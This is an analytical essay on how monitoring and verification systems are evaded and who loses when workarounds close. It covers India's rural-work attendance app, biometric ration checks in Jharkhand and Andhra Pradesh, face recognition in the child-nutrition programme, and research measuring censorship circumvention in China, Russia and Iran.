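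In July 2026 a new law replaced MGNREGS with VB-G RAM G, a scheme that guarantees 125 days of work a year. It kept the app and face authentication, with exceptions for technical and connection problems, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Viksit Bharat* (2026). That October the rural development minister, Shivraj Singh Chouhan, launched an upgraded app. Jagran's *अब नहीं मारी जाएगी असली मजदूरों की हक की कमाई* (2026) reports that the app tests whether the face on camera is live, checks the phone for tampering and uses AI to flag reused pictures. Wage payments are held until someone has verified the suspicious entries.

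These changes address the known tricks much more directly than more manual checks would. They also give more power to whoever verifies the flagged entries. Hindustan Times' *AI to drive planning, audits, fraud detection under VB-G RAM G* (2026) reports that AI will identify possible irregularities in the scheme while people make the final decisions. Holding back the money gives officials a reason to deal with a flag, but it doesn't ensure they do so honestly, and workers wait for their pay in the meantime.

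Supervisors can still record attendance offline where there is no network, and Andhrajyothy reports exemptions for elderly and disabled workers and for technical faults. These exceptions are necessary, but anyone who used to submit photographs of photographs now has a reason to use them instead. In mid-2025 about 4.4% of attendance bypassed the app. If that share rises sharply at sites where the new checks have flagged many entries, and phone coverage there hasn't worsened, people are probably now using the exceptions to commit fraud. Unannounced visits to these sites and to others would test this.

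### Feeding the app instead of doing the work

Accurate records can also mislead if producing them becomes officials' main task. In China this is known as "fingertip formalism". Local officials spend their time on check-ins, screenshots and online forms to show superiors that they are carrying out a policy, which leaves them less time to carry it out.

In December 2023 the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Chinese Communist Party body, issued guidelines telling government agencies not to force people to use official apps through daily check-ins, points rankings or minimum time online. The guidelines are good evidence that the practice was common enough to worry the centre, since a government gains little by inventing such a complaint about its own officials, but they don't show how much work it displaced.

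Suppose an official has to visit ten poor households a week and upload a photograph of each visit. The official could photograph ten doorsteps in an afternoon and never ask anyone what they need. Every picture would be recent, correctly located and of the right house, so it would pass checks for live images and duplicates. To detect this, an investigator would have to ask a sample of the households whether anyone had helped them and compare their answers with the uploads.

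The rules for NMMS created a similar risk. Full wages still required a finished task as well as two photographs, but the new checks concentrated on the photographs. A supervisor under pressure could submit every photograph on time and neglect measuring the work.

### What automation leaves open

Before automation, someone with an interest in the result could change a figure on its way to the centre. The jump in reported PM10 suggests how much this can matter. Real-time transmission largely removed that opportunity, but people could still interfere with the air at the inlet or hold a picture up to the camera. Better software can close some of these gaps. For example, a test for a live face should detect the picture. But software can't recover information that the sensor never collected, and AI surveillance that relies on false or incomplete records has the same limit.

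An independent check should therefore measure the result the authority cares about, rather than repeat the measurement people have learned to satisfy. For air pollution, inspectors could carry portable monitors to randomly chosen streets and compare the readings with those of the nearest official station. If the station consistently records cleaner air than the streets around it, its readings are a poor guide to what residents breathe. Someone may be spraying water near the station, or the authority may have put it where the air is cleaner.

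For rural public works, inspectors could measure the work itself. Suppose a worker in a certain type of soil digs one cubic metre a day, and the attendance rolls for a new pond show 500 days of labour. If the pond measures 300 cubic metres, the digging accounts for only 60% of the days claimed. Rock or silt could explain part of the gap, so a shortfall at one small pond would prove little, but a shortfall at most ponds in a random sample would be hard to explain away. A contractor could also dig the pond with an excavator and claim wages for labourers who never came. The volume would then match the false attendance rolls, so inspectors would also need to visit some sites unannounced during the digging.

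## Counting who loses when a workaround is closed

India distributes subsidized grain to about 800 million people through local ration shops. The dealers who run the shops used to receive a full quota every month, even if some people hadn't collected their share. This made it easy for dealers to steal grain, but also to be generous with it.

Drèze, Khera and Somanchi, in *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, illustrate this with two women. If Savitri doesn't get her 20 kg of rice one month, the dealer can sell it. Olasi, a widow living alone, keeps failing her identity check, but the dealer gives her rice anyway, since it costs him nothing. Both cases look the same on paper, because the shop should still have the grain and doesn't. A government that closes this gap will stop the theft from Savitri, but Olasi may go hungry.

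### What happens at the ration shop

A fingerprint check against Aadhaar, the national identity system, works in five steps:

1. A person enrols by giving fingerprints, iris scans and a photograph, and receives a 12-digit number.
2. Somebody links that number to the household's ration card.
3. At the shop, a member of the household puts a finger on a reader attached to a sales machine.
4. The machine sends the print over the internet to Aadhaar's servers, which compare it with the one on file.
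5. If the prints match, the dealer hands over the grain and the machine records the sale.

RICE Institute's *Aadhaar biometrics and the PDS in Jharkhand* points out that the machine, reader, connection and servers must all work at once. If each worked on 95% of attempts, independently of the others, all four would work together on only 81%.

Khera's *Aadhaar Failures* (2019) documents several problems: old age and manual labour wear down fingerprints, bedridden people can't get to the reader, and a misspelt name can prevent linking. Khera also cites a 2018 news report in which the Aadhaar authority put the failure rate for government services at 12%. Business Standard's *PDS focus should be on people, not fingerprints* describes a hawker who often made three trips for one month's ration because of poor connections. It also describes a couple who received nothing for months, although they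 had repeatedly given the dealer copies of their Aadhaar cards.

People grease their fingers to get a better scan, and relatives carry elderly women to the shop. Some dealers have machines that work offline. The Wire found that dealers used these almost exactly like the old paper register, except that people without Aadhaar got nothing.

Some dealers cheat customers by telling them that a successful scan has failed, then keeping the grain. Many also hand over slightly less than the customer is due, which a fingerprint check can't detect. In a 2017 survey by Drèze and others in the eastern state of Jharkhand, this cut averaged about 7% both before and after the fingerprint checks began.

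### The Jharkhand experiment

Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, tested identity checks in Jharkhand by working with the state to randomize the order in which 132 subdistricts introduced them. The 87 treatment subdistricts started about nine months before the other 45. The researchers surveyed households in early 2017, while those 45 still used the old system.

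The main outcome was leakage, the gap between the grain the government sent to shops and the grain households received. Leakage was about 20% under the old system, and the checks did not reduce it but did cause more wasted trips. Exclusion, where entitled people went without, rose by 2.4%, mostly among households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card. In the 2020 working paper, unlinked households lost an average of 10% of their benefits.

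Leakage didn't fall, partly because the state still sent dealers their full quota, so they could go on selling whatever people failed to collect. Identity fraud was also a small part of the problem, since at most 3% of ration cards were fake.

The 2017 survey of 890 randomly chosen households in 32 villages had reached a similar verdict, "pain without gain", but its estimates of exclusion were much higher than the experiment's, up to 20% in places with biometric checks. The survey counted people who went without their ration, including some who would have missed it anyway, while the experiment estimated how many more went without because of the checks. That makes the experiment the better guide to the effect of the checks, but the survey is better for estimating how many people needed help.

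### Fake cards and the government's defence

Jharkhand's food secretary said the reform was meant to curb identity fraud and seize "ghost" cards, according to Firstpost's *Digital push in Jharkhand goes awry*. In 2017 the state cancelled ration cards not linked to Aadhaar, and in September it announced that it had removed 1.1 million fakes. It later retracted the figure, as Jean Drèze wrote in The Hindu in January 2018.

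The experiment's data contradict the claim that these cards were fake. The state cancelled about 6% of cards in the study districts between October 2016 and May 2018. Since at most 3% were fake, at least half of the cancelled cards must have belonged to real households, even if the state caught every fake. Some of those households may have been ineligible, but Drèze and colleagues argue that they would have been a small minority. One cancelled card belonged to the family of Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old who died in September 2017 after prolonged hunger.

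The national government gave a different defence in the Supreme Court, acknowledging that many authentications failed but saying that people could use alternatives, such as a one-time password sent to a phone. The court's majority accepted this assurance in 2018. Khera found that such exceptions were rarely available in practice. An exception protects people only if the clerk or dealer serving them knows about it and is willing to use it.

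### Matching deliveries to the digital record

In July 2017 Jharkhand began a policy it called reconciliation. If the machine showed that a dealer had not distributed all of one month's grain, the state sent that much less the next month. The state wanted to make theft unprofitable, because a dealer who sold Savitri's rice would have to make up the shortage.

But the state also counted grain left over from earlier months. In the areas that had used the machines longest, the average dealer should have had more than 7,700 kg left, according to the records, or about a month's supply. Many dealers had already disposed of some or all of it. Deliveries in those areas fell by about 38%, and in the first month an additional 1.6 million people received nothing.

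After complaints from dealers and cardholders, the state granted exemptions, then suspended the policy within four months. It tried again in August 2018, after the study had ended. Between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate recipients lost access at some point during the reforms.

The two groups of economists disagree about whether reconciliation reduced corruption. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar argue that it did in *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, their reply to Drèze and colleagues. Reconciliation was not randomized, but leakage fell abruptly when it began, with no similar change for sugar, salt and kerosene, which the state did not reconcile. The effects were also larger in the subdistricts that had been randomly chosen to receive the machines first. Even before reconciliation, dealers there expected the bribe for a shop licence to fall by 72%, which suggests they thought there would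 be less to steal.

Drèze and colleagues reply that the state was mostly recovering grain that dealers had stored or stolen earlier, which it could do only once. By the fourth month, leakage was above its previous trend and recipients were still getting less. The evidence that leakage fell at first is strong, but it doesn't show that the improvement would have lasted.

Muralidharan and colleagues also estimated that if the state had ignored old stocks and started every dealer at zero, leakage would have fallen by less, but without significant harm to recipients on average. This estimate is a good reason to avoid retrospective penalties, but nobody has tested that approach directly. The average can also hide harm to people like Olasi, whose dealer would still have to account for any rice he gave her without a scan.

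### Weighing savings against lost rations

By the study's figures, an average dealer served about 300 cards. At five people per card and 5 kg per person, that is 7,500 kg a month, so a 38% cut from reconciliation removes 2,850 kg.

In 2017 families paid ₹1 a kilo for rice that cost ₹32 without the subsidy, so the cut saves the government about ₹31 a kilo, or ₹88,350. Some of that grain would have leaked and some would have reached families. Muralidharan and colleagues estimated the split for the first month and for all four months:

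| | First month | Four-month average |
|---|---|---|
| Taken from leakage | 66%, or 1,881 kg | 51%, or 1,454 kg |
| Taken from families | 34%, or 969 kg | 49%, or 1,397 kg |
| Savings at families' expense | about ₹30,000 | about ₹43,300 |
| Full monthly rations lost | 194 | 279 |

The government would record the whole ₹88,350 as savings, but the shop's 1,500 customers would have lost the equivalent of 194 to 279 full rations. Many people would lose only part of a ration, so the number affected could be higher.

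Whether that is acceptable depends on how much worse it is for a family to lose a kilo than for a dealer to steal one. If it is *w* times as bad, the cut does more good than harm only when

leakage prevented > *w* × food lost by families

The cut is justified only if *w* is below 1.94 (66 ÷ 34) with the first-month split, or below 1.04 (51 ÷ 49) with the four-month split. Anyone who thinks a hungry family's loss is at least twice as bad as a theft from the state should therefore reject the cut on either split. A longer-lasting reform could do better if the savings continued after families' losses had faded.

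### Why Andhra Pradesh did better

The same researchers had earlier studied a biometric system that produced much better results. In *Building State Capacity*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016) randomized the introduction of smartcards across 157 subdistricts in Andhra Pradesh with a combined population of 19 million. Recipients used the cards to collect pensions and public works wages.

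Leakage fell, and recipients overwhelmingly preferred the new system. According to the 2014 version of the paper, the time saved by public works participants was worth as much as the system cost. Outcomes improved across the whole range, from the worst-served recipients to the best-served, so it is less likely that the average hides a large group of losers, though some individuals could still have been worse off.

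| | Andhra Pradesh | Jharkhand |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Wages and pensions | Subsidized grain |
| Main aim | Better service | Lower spending |
| If authentication failed | Generous manual overrides | Usually no override in practice |
| Who gained from lower leakage | Recipients | The government, partly at recipients' expense |

Drèze and colleagues favour smartcards over online fingerprint checks because the cards are simpler and more reliable. Muralidharan and colleagues put more weight on the states' aims. They found no sign that the checks in Jharkhand did more harm where connections were worse or where shops had to work online. Andhra Pradesh also placed payment agents in villages, so people had a shorter distance to travel.

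The aims and the overrides seem the more convincing explanation, but no experiment has varied them while keeping everything else the same. Andhra Pradesh also had unusually capable administrators and strong political support, according to VoxDev's *Smartcards for smarter payments*. Khera reported in 2019 that even there, some 20,000 pensioners could not get their pensions despite a working exemption system. Still, leakage fell there with overrides in place, so a state can reduce theft without refusing everyone who fails a check.

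### Face recognition for food rations

India has since introduced a similar check in its nutrition programme for mothers and young children. Since 1 July 2025, workers at village centres called anganwadis have had to match each recipient's face before handing out take-home rations. An app update on 30 June removed the option to skip the scan, according to Counterview (2025).

The recipient first verifies her Aadhaar details and has a live photograph taken. The worker's phone then matches her face at each distribution, or scans a parent or guardian on behalf of a young child. The ministry says this gets food to the rightful person and that the matching works offline and on cheap phones, in a statement carried by NewKerala (*Face capturing, e-KYC completed for 75.12 per cent of eligible beneficiaries*).

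In *AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food To Pregnant Women Across India*, Rizwan (2026) describes women whose faces no longer matched their old identity photographs. One mother's photograph was eight years old. She also couldn't receive the one-time password because the phone linked to her Aadhaar number was with her husband in Delhi.

By the end of 2025, 27.9 million of 47.3 million eligible people (59%) had received rations through face recognition. Failed scans don't account for all of the other 19.4 million. About 2.2 million had not completed the initial paperwork, some centres had no food to distribute, and some workers may have handed out food without a scan. The ministry has not published figures on how much fraud the system has prevented, so the calculation that the Jharkhand study allows is not yet possible for this programme.

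One worker in Jharkhand was told to remove at least four children from the app after scans repeatedly failed to match their mothers' faces. She kept feeding them from whatever supplies she had. But a supervisor warned workers in a message that future deliveries would depend on the number of successful scans. Like reconciliation, this would leave her no spare food for children missing from the app.

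Workers also told Rizwan that supervisors wanted the dashboard to show 100% completion and instructed them to replace people who kept failing. If 80 of a centre's 100 recipients pass, deleting the other 20 raises the completion rate from 80% to 100% without feeding any more people.

Officials have since added some alternatives. In February 2026 an app update let pregnant and nursing women use other identity documents with a supervisor's approval. Jagran reported in October that one district in Uttar Pradesh now lets elderly people whose biometrics fail use a one-time password to collect ordinary grain rations. Patrika reported the same month that the Aadhaar authority had launched face authentication for grain rations too.

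By July 2026, 99.7% of ration cards were linked to Aadhaar, according to Kashmir Life's *Centre Says 99.7 Per Cent PDS Ration Cards Aadhaar-Linked*. This should mean fewer people are turned away for lack of a link, but a household with a linked card can still have members who aren't linked. In 2017, Jharkhand gave a family of five 15 kg instead of 25 kg if only three members had linked their numbers. Linking also does not stop all false claims. An audit in Odisha found 2,487 cases of rations drawn in the names of dead people, according to The New Indian Express's *2.4K ‘dead’ workers use Aadhaar to get PDS benefits in Odisha* (2026).

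The government may now replace Aadhaar with voter IDs as the identity document for its schemes. On 30 October a minister said Aadhaar would no longer be the basis for them. *The hidden cost of voter-ID link with welfare* (Governance Now, 2026) warns that the plan to use voter IDs could exclude people whose names officials have removed from the electoral rolls.

To count who loses when a workaround is closed, investigators should save the list of food recipients before the change and later visit a random sample of the people on it, including those officials have since deleted. They should check who is still entitled and who received food, and ask those who went without what happened. A sample drawn from the current list would miss everyone already removed.

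## Measuring who gets past internet censorship

Since 2003, China has blocked many foreign websites with a filtering system called the Great Firewall. VPNs and similar tools can get past it, but few people use them. In a 2018 draft of *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang cite an estimate that about 3% of Chinese internet users regularly bought such tools. They also cite a 2015 survey that put the share of city residents who got past the firewall at about 5%.

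The firewall makes no difference to what some of the other 95% or more read, because they would not open a blocked site even if they could. Judging its real reach therefore requires measuring how many people could get past it, how many do, and what changes when they do.

### What each method counts

| Method | What it is good for | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys | Who knows about the tools and admits to using them | People may hide their use, or not know that a site is blocked |
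| App downloads | Sudden changes in demand | One person can download several tools and use none of them |
| Posts on blocked sites | A minimum number of people getting through | Silent readers don't appear, and people who reveal their location are unusual |
| Network measurement | Whether connections work | It counts addresses or traffic, not people |
| Experiments | What access changes | Volunteers may be unusual, and a small trial gives the government no reason to react |

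Fear can distort survey answers in an authoritarian country, so Chen and Yang tested for it among students in Beijing. Half the students saw four harmless statements and reported how many they agreed with. They then answered a direct question about whether they completely trusted the central government, and 68.9% said no. The other half saw the same four statements plus one about trust in the government, and reported only how many of the five they agreed with, so nobody could tell what any one student thought about the government. If the two groups averaged 2.0 and 2.3, for example, about 30% must have agreed with the added statement. By this method, 69.7% did not completely trust the government, almost the same as with the direct question. The students apparently weren't hiding their views, but they answered in 2015 and with a promise of confidentiality.

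Two sound measures of bypassing can also give very different numbers. The political scientists William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts estimated in 2018 that about 160,000 people a day had been posting on Twitter from mainland China in 2014, or 0.026% of its internet users. That is less than a hundredth of the 3% figure, which counts people who buy tools rather than people who posted publicly on one site on one day.

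### Free access for students in Beijing

The best evidence on what access changes comes from an experiment that Chen and Yang published in 2019. In November 2015 they recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two Beijing universities, without mentioning censorship. Of these, 331 already used a tool to get past the firewall. They made up 22% of the participants at the elite university and 3.4% at the lower-ranked one. Chen and Yang followed these students for comparison and randomly divided the other 1,476 into four groups:

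| | No free access | Free access |
|---|---|---|
| No encouragement | 185 | 313 |
| Encouragement | 328 | 650 |

Free access meant an 18-month subscription to one of the best tools on the Chinese market, which normally cost $25 a month and took less than a minute to set up. Encouragement meant two months of newsletters about blocked news sites, then two months in which students could enter four quizzes. A correct answer earned $2.50, and students could find it within minutes on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition, which the firewall blocked. The study included a group with encouragement but no access to test whether the newsletters and quizzes alone changed students' survey answers.

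Among students who got access without encouragement, 55% activated it. About 73% of those went on to use it regularly, which Chen and Yang defined as more than 40 days after the encouragement period. Fewer than 5% of the regular users visited foreign news sites more than twice a week:

0.55 × 0.73 × 0.05 ≈ 0.02

Out of 100 students who could read foreign news for free, about 40 regularly used the tool and no more than two regularly read the news. Chen and Yang also gave some of the students a free subscription to a Chinese video service, and 86% activated it within a week, so the low numbers weren't simply due to students missing the email.

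With encouragement, activation rose by 14 percentage points. The newsletters had no visible effect on reading, but during the quizzes, students who had activated the tool spent an average of 5.6 minutes a week on the *New York Times*. They kept reading after the payments stopped. Over the following year, students with both access and encouragement spent 3.4 minutes a week more on the site than those with access alone, about a quarter of the 12.9 minutes that the newspaper's paying subscribers in the United States averaged. The students also read more when there was more news that Chinese media would not report. In the week the Panama Papers revealed the offshore companies of politicians and their families, the students' reading time was 157% above its average.

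Yang told the American Economic Association, "We need to tell people where to look." The experiment suggests that this may not be enough, since students got that information in the newsletters but responded only to the quizzes. But every student received the newsletters first, so the quizzes might have worked less well on their own.

The reading changed what students thought. By the end, those with access and encouragement knew more about censored events, expected slower economic growth, were more sceptical of the government and were more likely to plan on graduate school abroad, but they were no more likely to plan to protest. On a scale combining all these outcomes, the median student moved from the 47th percentile to the 55th. Some of the knowledge also spread to roommates. A student was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about a sensitive event correctly if a roommate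 who actively read foreign news knew about it.

When the free subscription ran out, about 23% of the students with access and encouragement paid to renew it. This is a weak sign of political interest, because nearly 21% of the students with access alone also intended to renew, and they had used the subscription for Google, YouTube and Facebook, with hardly any of them using it for foreign news.

Regular users without encouragement spent 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, but encryption hid what they read on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. Some of it could have been political, though Chen and Yang found that total time on foreign sites did not rise when sensitive news broke, which makes this less likely. About 24% of participants had dropped out by the final survey, at similar rates in every group. A larger problem is that students at elite universities represent the whole population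 poorly, and those who most wanted access already had it and were not randomly assigned.

Lifting the block barely changed how much foreign news the blocked students read. By that measure, the block's immediate reach was close to zero, even though almost none of these students had been getting past it.

### The day Instagram stopped working

On 29 September 2014, three days after mass protests began in Hong Kong, China suddenly blocked Instagram. Hobbs and Roberts counted the people who posted there with a location tag in mainland China. Their sample averaged 6,368 such users a day before the block and 3,376 after it, so 53% kept posting. The drop was substantial, but far more people got past the block than the usual estimates of 3% to 5% would suggest.

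Some of those who stayed must already have had a VPN, but many apparently did not, since one VPN app rose overnight from 1,229th place to sixth in Apple's download rankings. Hobbs and Roberts estimate that 8 to 16 million people got past the firewall to keep using Instagram, though this depends on rough guesses about how many users Instagram had in China and how many of them tagged their location.

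A tool that restores access to one blocked site usually restores access to others, so people who only wanted Instagram back after China blocked it in September 2014 could also reach other censored sites. Hobbs and Roberts call this a "gateway effect". On the day of the block, sign-ups from the mainland to Twitter, which had been inaccessible there since 2009, jumped by more than 600%. The new users differed from the mainland's existing Twitter users, who were unusually international. Almost 80% of the accounts the new users followed first belonged to entertainers, artists or athletes. Yet within a day or so they were tweeting about Hong Kong politics about as often as the older users. Views of blocked Chinese Wikipedia pages also rose sharply, including pages on the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown.

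The block, rather than the protests themselves, seems to have caused the surge. The first two days of protest had brought few new mainland users to Twitter, and Twitter use in Hong Kong, where the firewall doesn't apply, did not jump on the day of the block. The Wikipedia figures are weaker evidence because they include readers of Chinese anywhere in the world.

### The pandemic

A crisis can have a similar effect even without a new block. Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China*, studied the weeks around 23 January 2020, when the government locked down Wuhan. The number of people posting in Chinese on Twitter from mainland locations rose to 1.4 times its earlier level and was still about 10% above that level after the lockdown. In Hubei, the province around Wuhan, Twitter activity doubled and was still at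 that level a month later.

Chang and colleagues estimate that Twitter gained about 320,000 new users. They applied the 10% rise to an outside estimate of 3.2 million users in China, which assumes that people who never tag their location behaved like those who do. The evidence that the new habits lasted is firmer. A year later, 88% to 90% of the mainland accounts that had begun following foreign news organizations, citizen journalists and activists during the lockdown still followed them.

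During the lockdown, views of Chinese Wikipedia pages about past leaders also rose by 42% relative to the rest of the site. Chang and colleagues argue that this increase in reading about history is specific to censored countries. Relative views of the equivalent pages fell in Persian and Russian, whose Wikipedias were not censored, but rose by 21% in German and 17% in Italian. The Chinese increase was therefore larger but not unique, and a crisis may lead people in many countries to read about past leaders.

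### Is friction enough?

Roberts (2014), in *Fear, Friction, and Flooding*, distinguishes three ways to control information online. Fear deters people with the threat of punishment, friction makes information slower or harder to get, and flooding buries it under distractions. Roberts argues that friction is the main way censorship affects ordinary people. They are impatient and have plenty of other things to read, so a small inconvenience turns them away, especially if they don't notice it. Chang and colleagues cite a survey by Roberts in which very few people got past the firewall, because they either didn't know it existed or found getting around it too much bother.

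The Instagram block fits this argument well. Friction should fail when people already have a habit, can't easily replace what they lost, and notice the loss all at once. According to Hobbs and Roberts, users who had received more likes and comments before the block were more likely to stay on Instagram.

The Beijing experiment is a harder test of Roberts's argument, because it removed nearly all the friction and students still didn't read foreign news. Friction therefore can't be the whole explanation, at least in the short run. The argument still holds if years of friction had left the students with no habit of reading foreign news and little idea of its value. The quizzes support this, since a few paid visits were enough to create a lasting habit.

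Fear seems a weaker explanation for these students, because $2.50 would hardly have persuaded someone who expected punishment. About 77% of the men and 62% of the women in the study also used the tool for pornography at least once, although they knew it logged their browsing.

A comparison with Hong Kong gives some idea of the long-run effect. Hobbs and Roberts estimated that 1.7% of internet users there posted on Twitter each day, about 65 times the rate on the mainland. A student who gets a VPN today doesn't close this gap, because the student's friends are on Weibo and WeChat, the Chinese services that grew behind the firewall. The block and these domestic substitutes now both keep people off Twitter, and no experiment on individuals can separate their effects.

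Roberts's argument also helps explain why a government might prefer a block that some people can get past. Companies need foreign connections. In Chen and Yang's sample, the students who already had circumvention tools came from richer and politically better-connected families, whose frustration could cause trouble for the state. Letting such people through may do little harm if nobody else is trying to get through. *Censorship Chokepoints* (Zhang and Sastry, 2025), a review of censorship methods, makes a related distinction between "hard" controls, such as deleting an account, and "soft" ones, such as slowing a connection or quietly lowering a page in search results. Zhang and Sastry expect milder reactions to soft controls because users may not notice them.

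It is hard to tell whether China tolerates the VPNs that still work or is unable to block them. Chen and Yang point out that China disrupts some cheaper VPNs during sensitive periods, such as the annual session of parliament in March, so it could do more than it does on an ordinary day. That doesn't prove it could block every tool permanently. Judging by their model, the arrangement is stable only while demand stays low. Giving many more students free access would not spread censored news through the student population, but giving all students both free access and encouragement would. The model assumes that the government wouldn't respond, which is unlikely.

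### Russia blocks what people already use

Russia in 2026 did much of what a censor should avoid, according to the friction argument. After tolerating foreign apps for years, it blocked WhatsApp and restricted Telegram, which people used every day to talk to family and clients. Officials promoted a state-controlled messenger, MAX, instead. In March, people downloaded the five most popular VPNs from Google's app store 9.2 million times, 14 times as many as a year earlier, according to *Two phones and an app* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

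The 9.2 million downloads are strong evidence of a surge in demand, but they could come from 9.2 million people with one app each or 2.3 million people who tried four. The regulator, Roskomnadzor, has restricted hundreds of VPNs, and each time one stops working its users have to find another, so successful blocking can increase downloads. Human Rights Watch's *Russia Crackdown on Bypassing Online Censorship* (2026) reports that removals of apps from the stores are increasing, which could reduce recorded downloads while people keep using the copies they have.

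Using a VPN is still legal in Russia, and the state has mostly put pressure on companies rather than users. Since 2017 VPN providers have had to block banned sites for their Russian customers or be blocked themselves, according to Meduza's *Russia has spent a decade trying to stop people from bypassing internet* (2026). A 2019 law required every telecoms operator to install equipment that lets Roskomnadzor filter traffic directly. Since September 2025 individuals can also be fined 3,000 to 5,000 roubles for deliberately searching for material on the state's extremist list, whether or not they use a VPN.

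In April 2026, on Roskomnadzor's instructions, government offices, banks and large online shops began turning away visitors to their websites who had a VPN switched on. An interior designer in Moscow described switching a VPN on to write to friends abroad, switching it off to buy a train ticket, and using a second phone to read clients' messages on MAX. A shop's records would show this person as a customer without a VPN, so counting VPN users at domestic sites will miss many of them.

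Traffic to Wildberries, Russia's largest online retailer, fell by 10% as the restriction took effect. The timing suggests that it also affected businesses that had nothing to do with politics, but Reuters did not compare Wildberries with shops that still accepted VPN users.

The blocking then became more aggressive. On 4 August users reported trouble with more than 20 VPNs, though some were working again the next day, according to TechRadar's *The largest in history*. Within a week of the parliamentary elections in September, ten services reported tighter restrictions, and one had to replace eight servers in five days (Meduza's *Russia steps up VPN blocking after parliamentary elections* (2026)). The head of the VPN Guild, an industry group, said that pressure had been building since early August and that some services had seen no increase, so the timing is only weak evidence that the government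 waited for the vote. These reports come from the companies under attack, and they are better evidence of the state's effort than of how many users it has stopped.

The Russian government plans to keep making its censorship harder to get past. Its budget for the next three years includes a record 60 billion roubles for filtering, and Meduza reports proposals to make mobile internet much more expensive for VPN users and to have the FSB, the security service, supervise companies' private networks. Eckel reports in *Russia Wants To Build a State-Run VPN* that a June proposal for such a service left people in the industry unimpressed. A state-run VPN could give businesses the foreign connections they need while letting the state see who uses them.

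### Shutdowns and approved services

Russia also switches off mobile internet, saying that Ukrainian drones use it to navigate. A shutdown in Moscow lasted 19 days in March. Pedler (2026), in *Map shows scale of Russia's growing internet crackdown*, reports that Amnezia, a VPN provider with an interest in the subject, counted 80 disruptions in 36 regions between 15 September and 20 October. One disruption might last a few hours or three days, and home connections often keep working, so the total doesn't measure how many people were offline.

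In September 2025 the authorities created a register of "socially significant services" that operators should keep available during a shutdown, including state media, MAX and the social network VK, according to Vesteinsson (2026), in *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*, the main essay in Freedom House's annual survey, *Freedom on the Net 2026*. But around the Victory Day holiday in May, people reported that even the listed services were unavailable.

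Iran has gone much further. In January 2026, as security forces killed thousands of protesters, the government cut almost the whole country off from the internet for 20 days by Vesteinsson's count. Human Rights Watch's *Iran internet shutdown violates rights escalates risks to civilians* (2026) gives 21. The government imposed another shutdown on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked. Most people lost access to the global internet for about 88 days, the longest national shutdown that Freedom House has recorded in 16 years of these surveys.

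Outsiders can measure such a shutdown by sending signals to internet addresses in the country and counting the replies. IODA, a project that tracks internet outages, reported in *From War to Sovereignty* (2026) that responses from Iran fell to about 3% of normal on 28 February and had not recovered by late April. The share of Iranians online could have differed from 3%, because one address can serve a whole office, many people could still use Iran's domestic network, and a household with an illegal satellite terminal might not be counted.

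IODA's data also showed that the second shutdown was more selective. In January, even the domestic network had failed for about ten days. By late April, Google Search was back on the domestic network, so its recovery did not show that people could reach the outside world. Google Maps was not available on that network, yet its use had begun to rise slightly. IODA interprets this rise as a sign of "Internet Pro", a service the government had introduced on 14 April for selected businesses and officials.

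According to Vesteinsson, Internet Pro cost five times as much as an ordinary connection, and subscribers had to consent to surveillance. OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026) reports that senior officials received SIM cards that gave them access to the global internet. The government also raised the price of state-backed VPNs and jammed signals from the satellite service Starlink. At least one man accused of having a Starlink terminal died after a violent arrest.

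These products are exception routes in the sense used for hospitals. A company that buys Internet Pro is paying the authority for permission and giving it a record of what the company does, rather than getting past the control.

### From a list of bans to a list of permissions

Ordinary censorship uses a blocklist of banned sites and leaves everything else open. During the shutdowns, Iran and parts of Russia used something closer to an allowlist, blocking everything that hadn't been approved. A blocklist can miss sites that officials want to ban, while an allowlist can block sites they have no objection to. Suppose people in a country use 1,000 foreign sites, and officials want to keep out 100 of them. A blocklist that misses 20 of the 100 leaves those 20 open. An allowlist of 300 harmless sites blocks all 100, along with 600 sites that nobody meant to ban.

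A strict allowlist is also harder to get past than a blocklist, because it blocks unknown VPNs by default. Officials enforcing a blocklist have to keep finding new VPNs, and any VPN they miss gives its users access to every blocked site. Under a strict allowlist, fewer people could get past the censorship even if many more wanted to, so low VPN use is no longer a sign of low demand.

It is less clear whether governments in general are moving this way. In Iran, connections began to return on 26 May, but slowly and unevenly, and Filterwatch's *The Illusion of Reconnection* (2026) argues that a permanent hybrid may be taking shape. Russia applies its allowlist mainly during mobile shutdowns and otherwise keeps adding to its bans. Both countries were at war. Kyrgyzstan has given a state company a monopoly on international traffic, which would make an allowlist easier to impose but is not itself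 one. Bangladesh has moved in the other direction and had its first year without a shutdown since 2016. Vesteinsson's survey covers 38 countries, but its main examples of this shift are Iran and Russia.

Cost may be what limits the trend. A member of Iran's Chamber of Commerce estimated the direct loss at $30 million to $40 million a day, with indirect losses perhaps twice as large. Over 88 days the direct loss alone would be:

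88 × $30–40 million ≈ $2.6–3.5 billion

The economic damage from the internet restrictions is hard to separate from the damage done by air strikes and an American blockade of Iranian ports in the same months. But about 10 million Iranians have jobs that depend on the internet, according to the communications minister, and Internet Pro reached only a few of them. Shops with a working connection can't sell much to customers who are offline, and IODA cites a report that online retail collapsed despite Internet Pro.

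Russia's leaders also suffered politically. President Putin's approval rating fell from 75.1% in February to 65.6% in April, according to a state pollster, although higher prices, taxes and the war probably contributed. The Moscow outage annoyed senior officials who relied on Telegram to get voters to the polls. Reuters' sources said even loyal officials used VPNs and kept MAX on a separate phone. In April Putin instructed the government to act with more restraint and told lawmakers it was "counterproductive" to rely only on bans. The tighter blocking in August and September suggests that the political damage was not enough to change the policy for long.

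Selling or granting permission to bypass censorship also makes one of the best ways to measure evasion unreliable. A tweet from an address in mainland China in 2014 was good evidence that somebody had got past the firewall, but a tweet from Iran in 2026 could equally mean that the state had let the user through. ASL19's *Internet Shutdown For The Many, Access For The Few* (2026) found nearly 40,000 posts in its sample during the wartime shutdown, many of them from media organizations, members of parliament, military channels and government supporters. A researcher who treated these as posts by ordinary Iranians who had evaded censorship would overestimate how many were getting through and badly misjudge public opinion. Researchers need to identify the accounts with official access first and count the rest separately.

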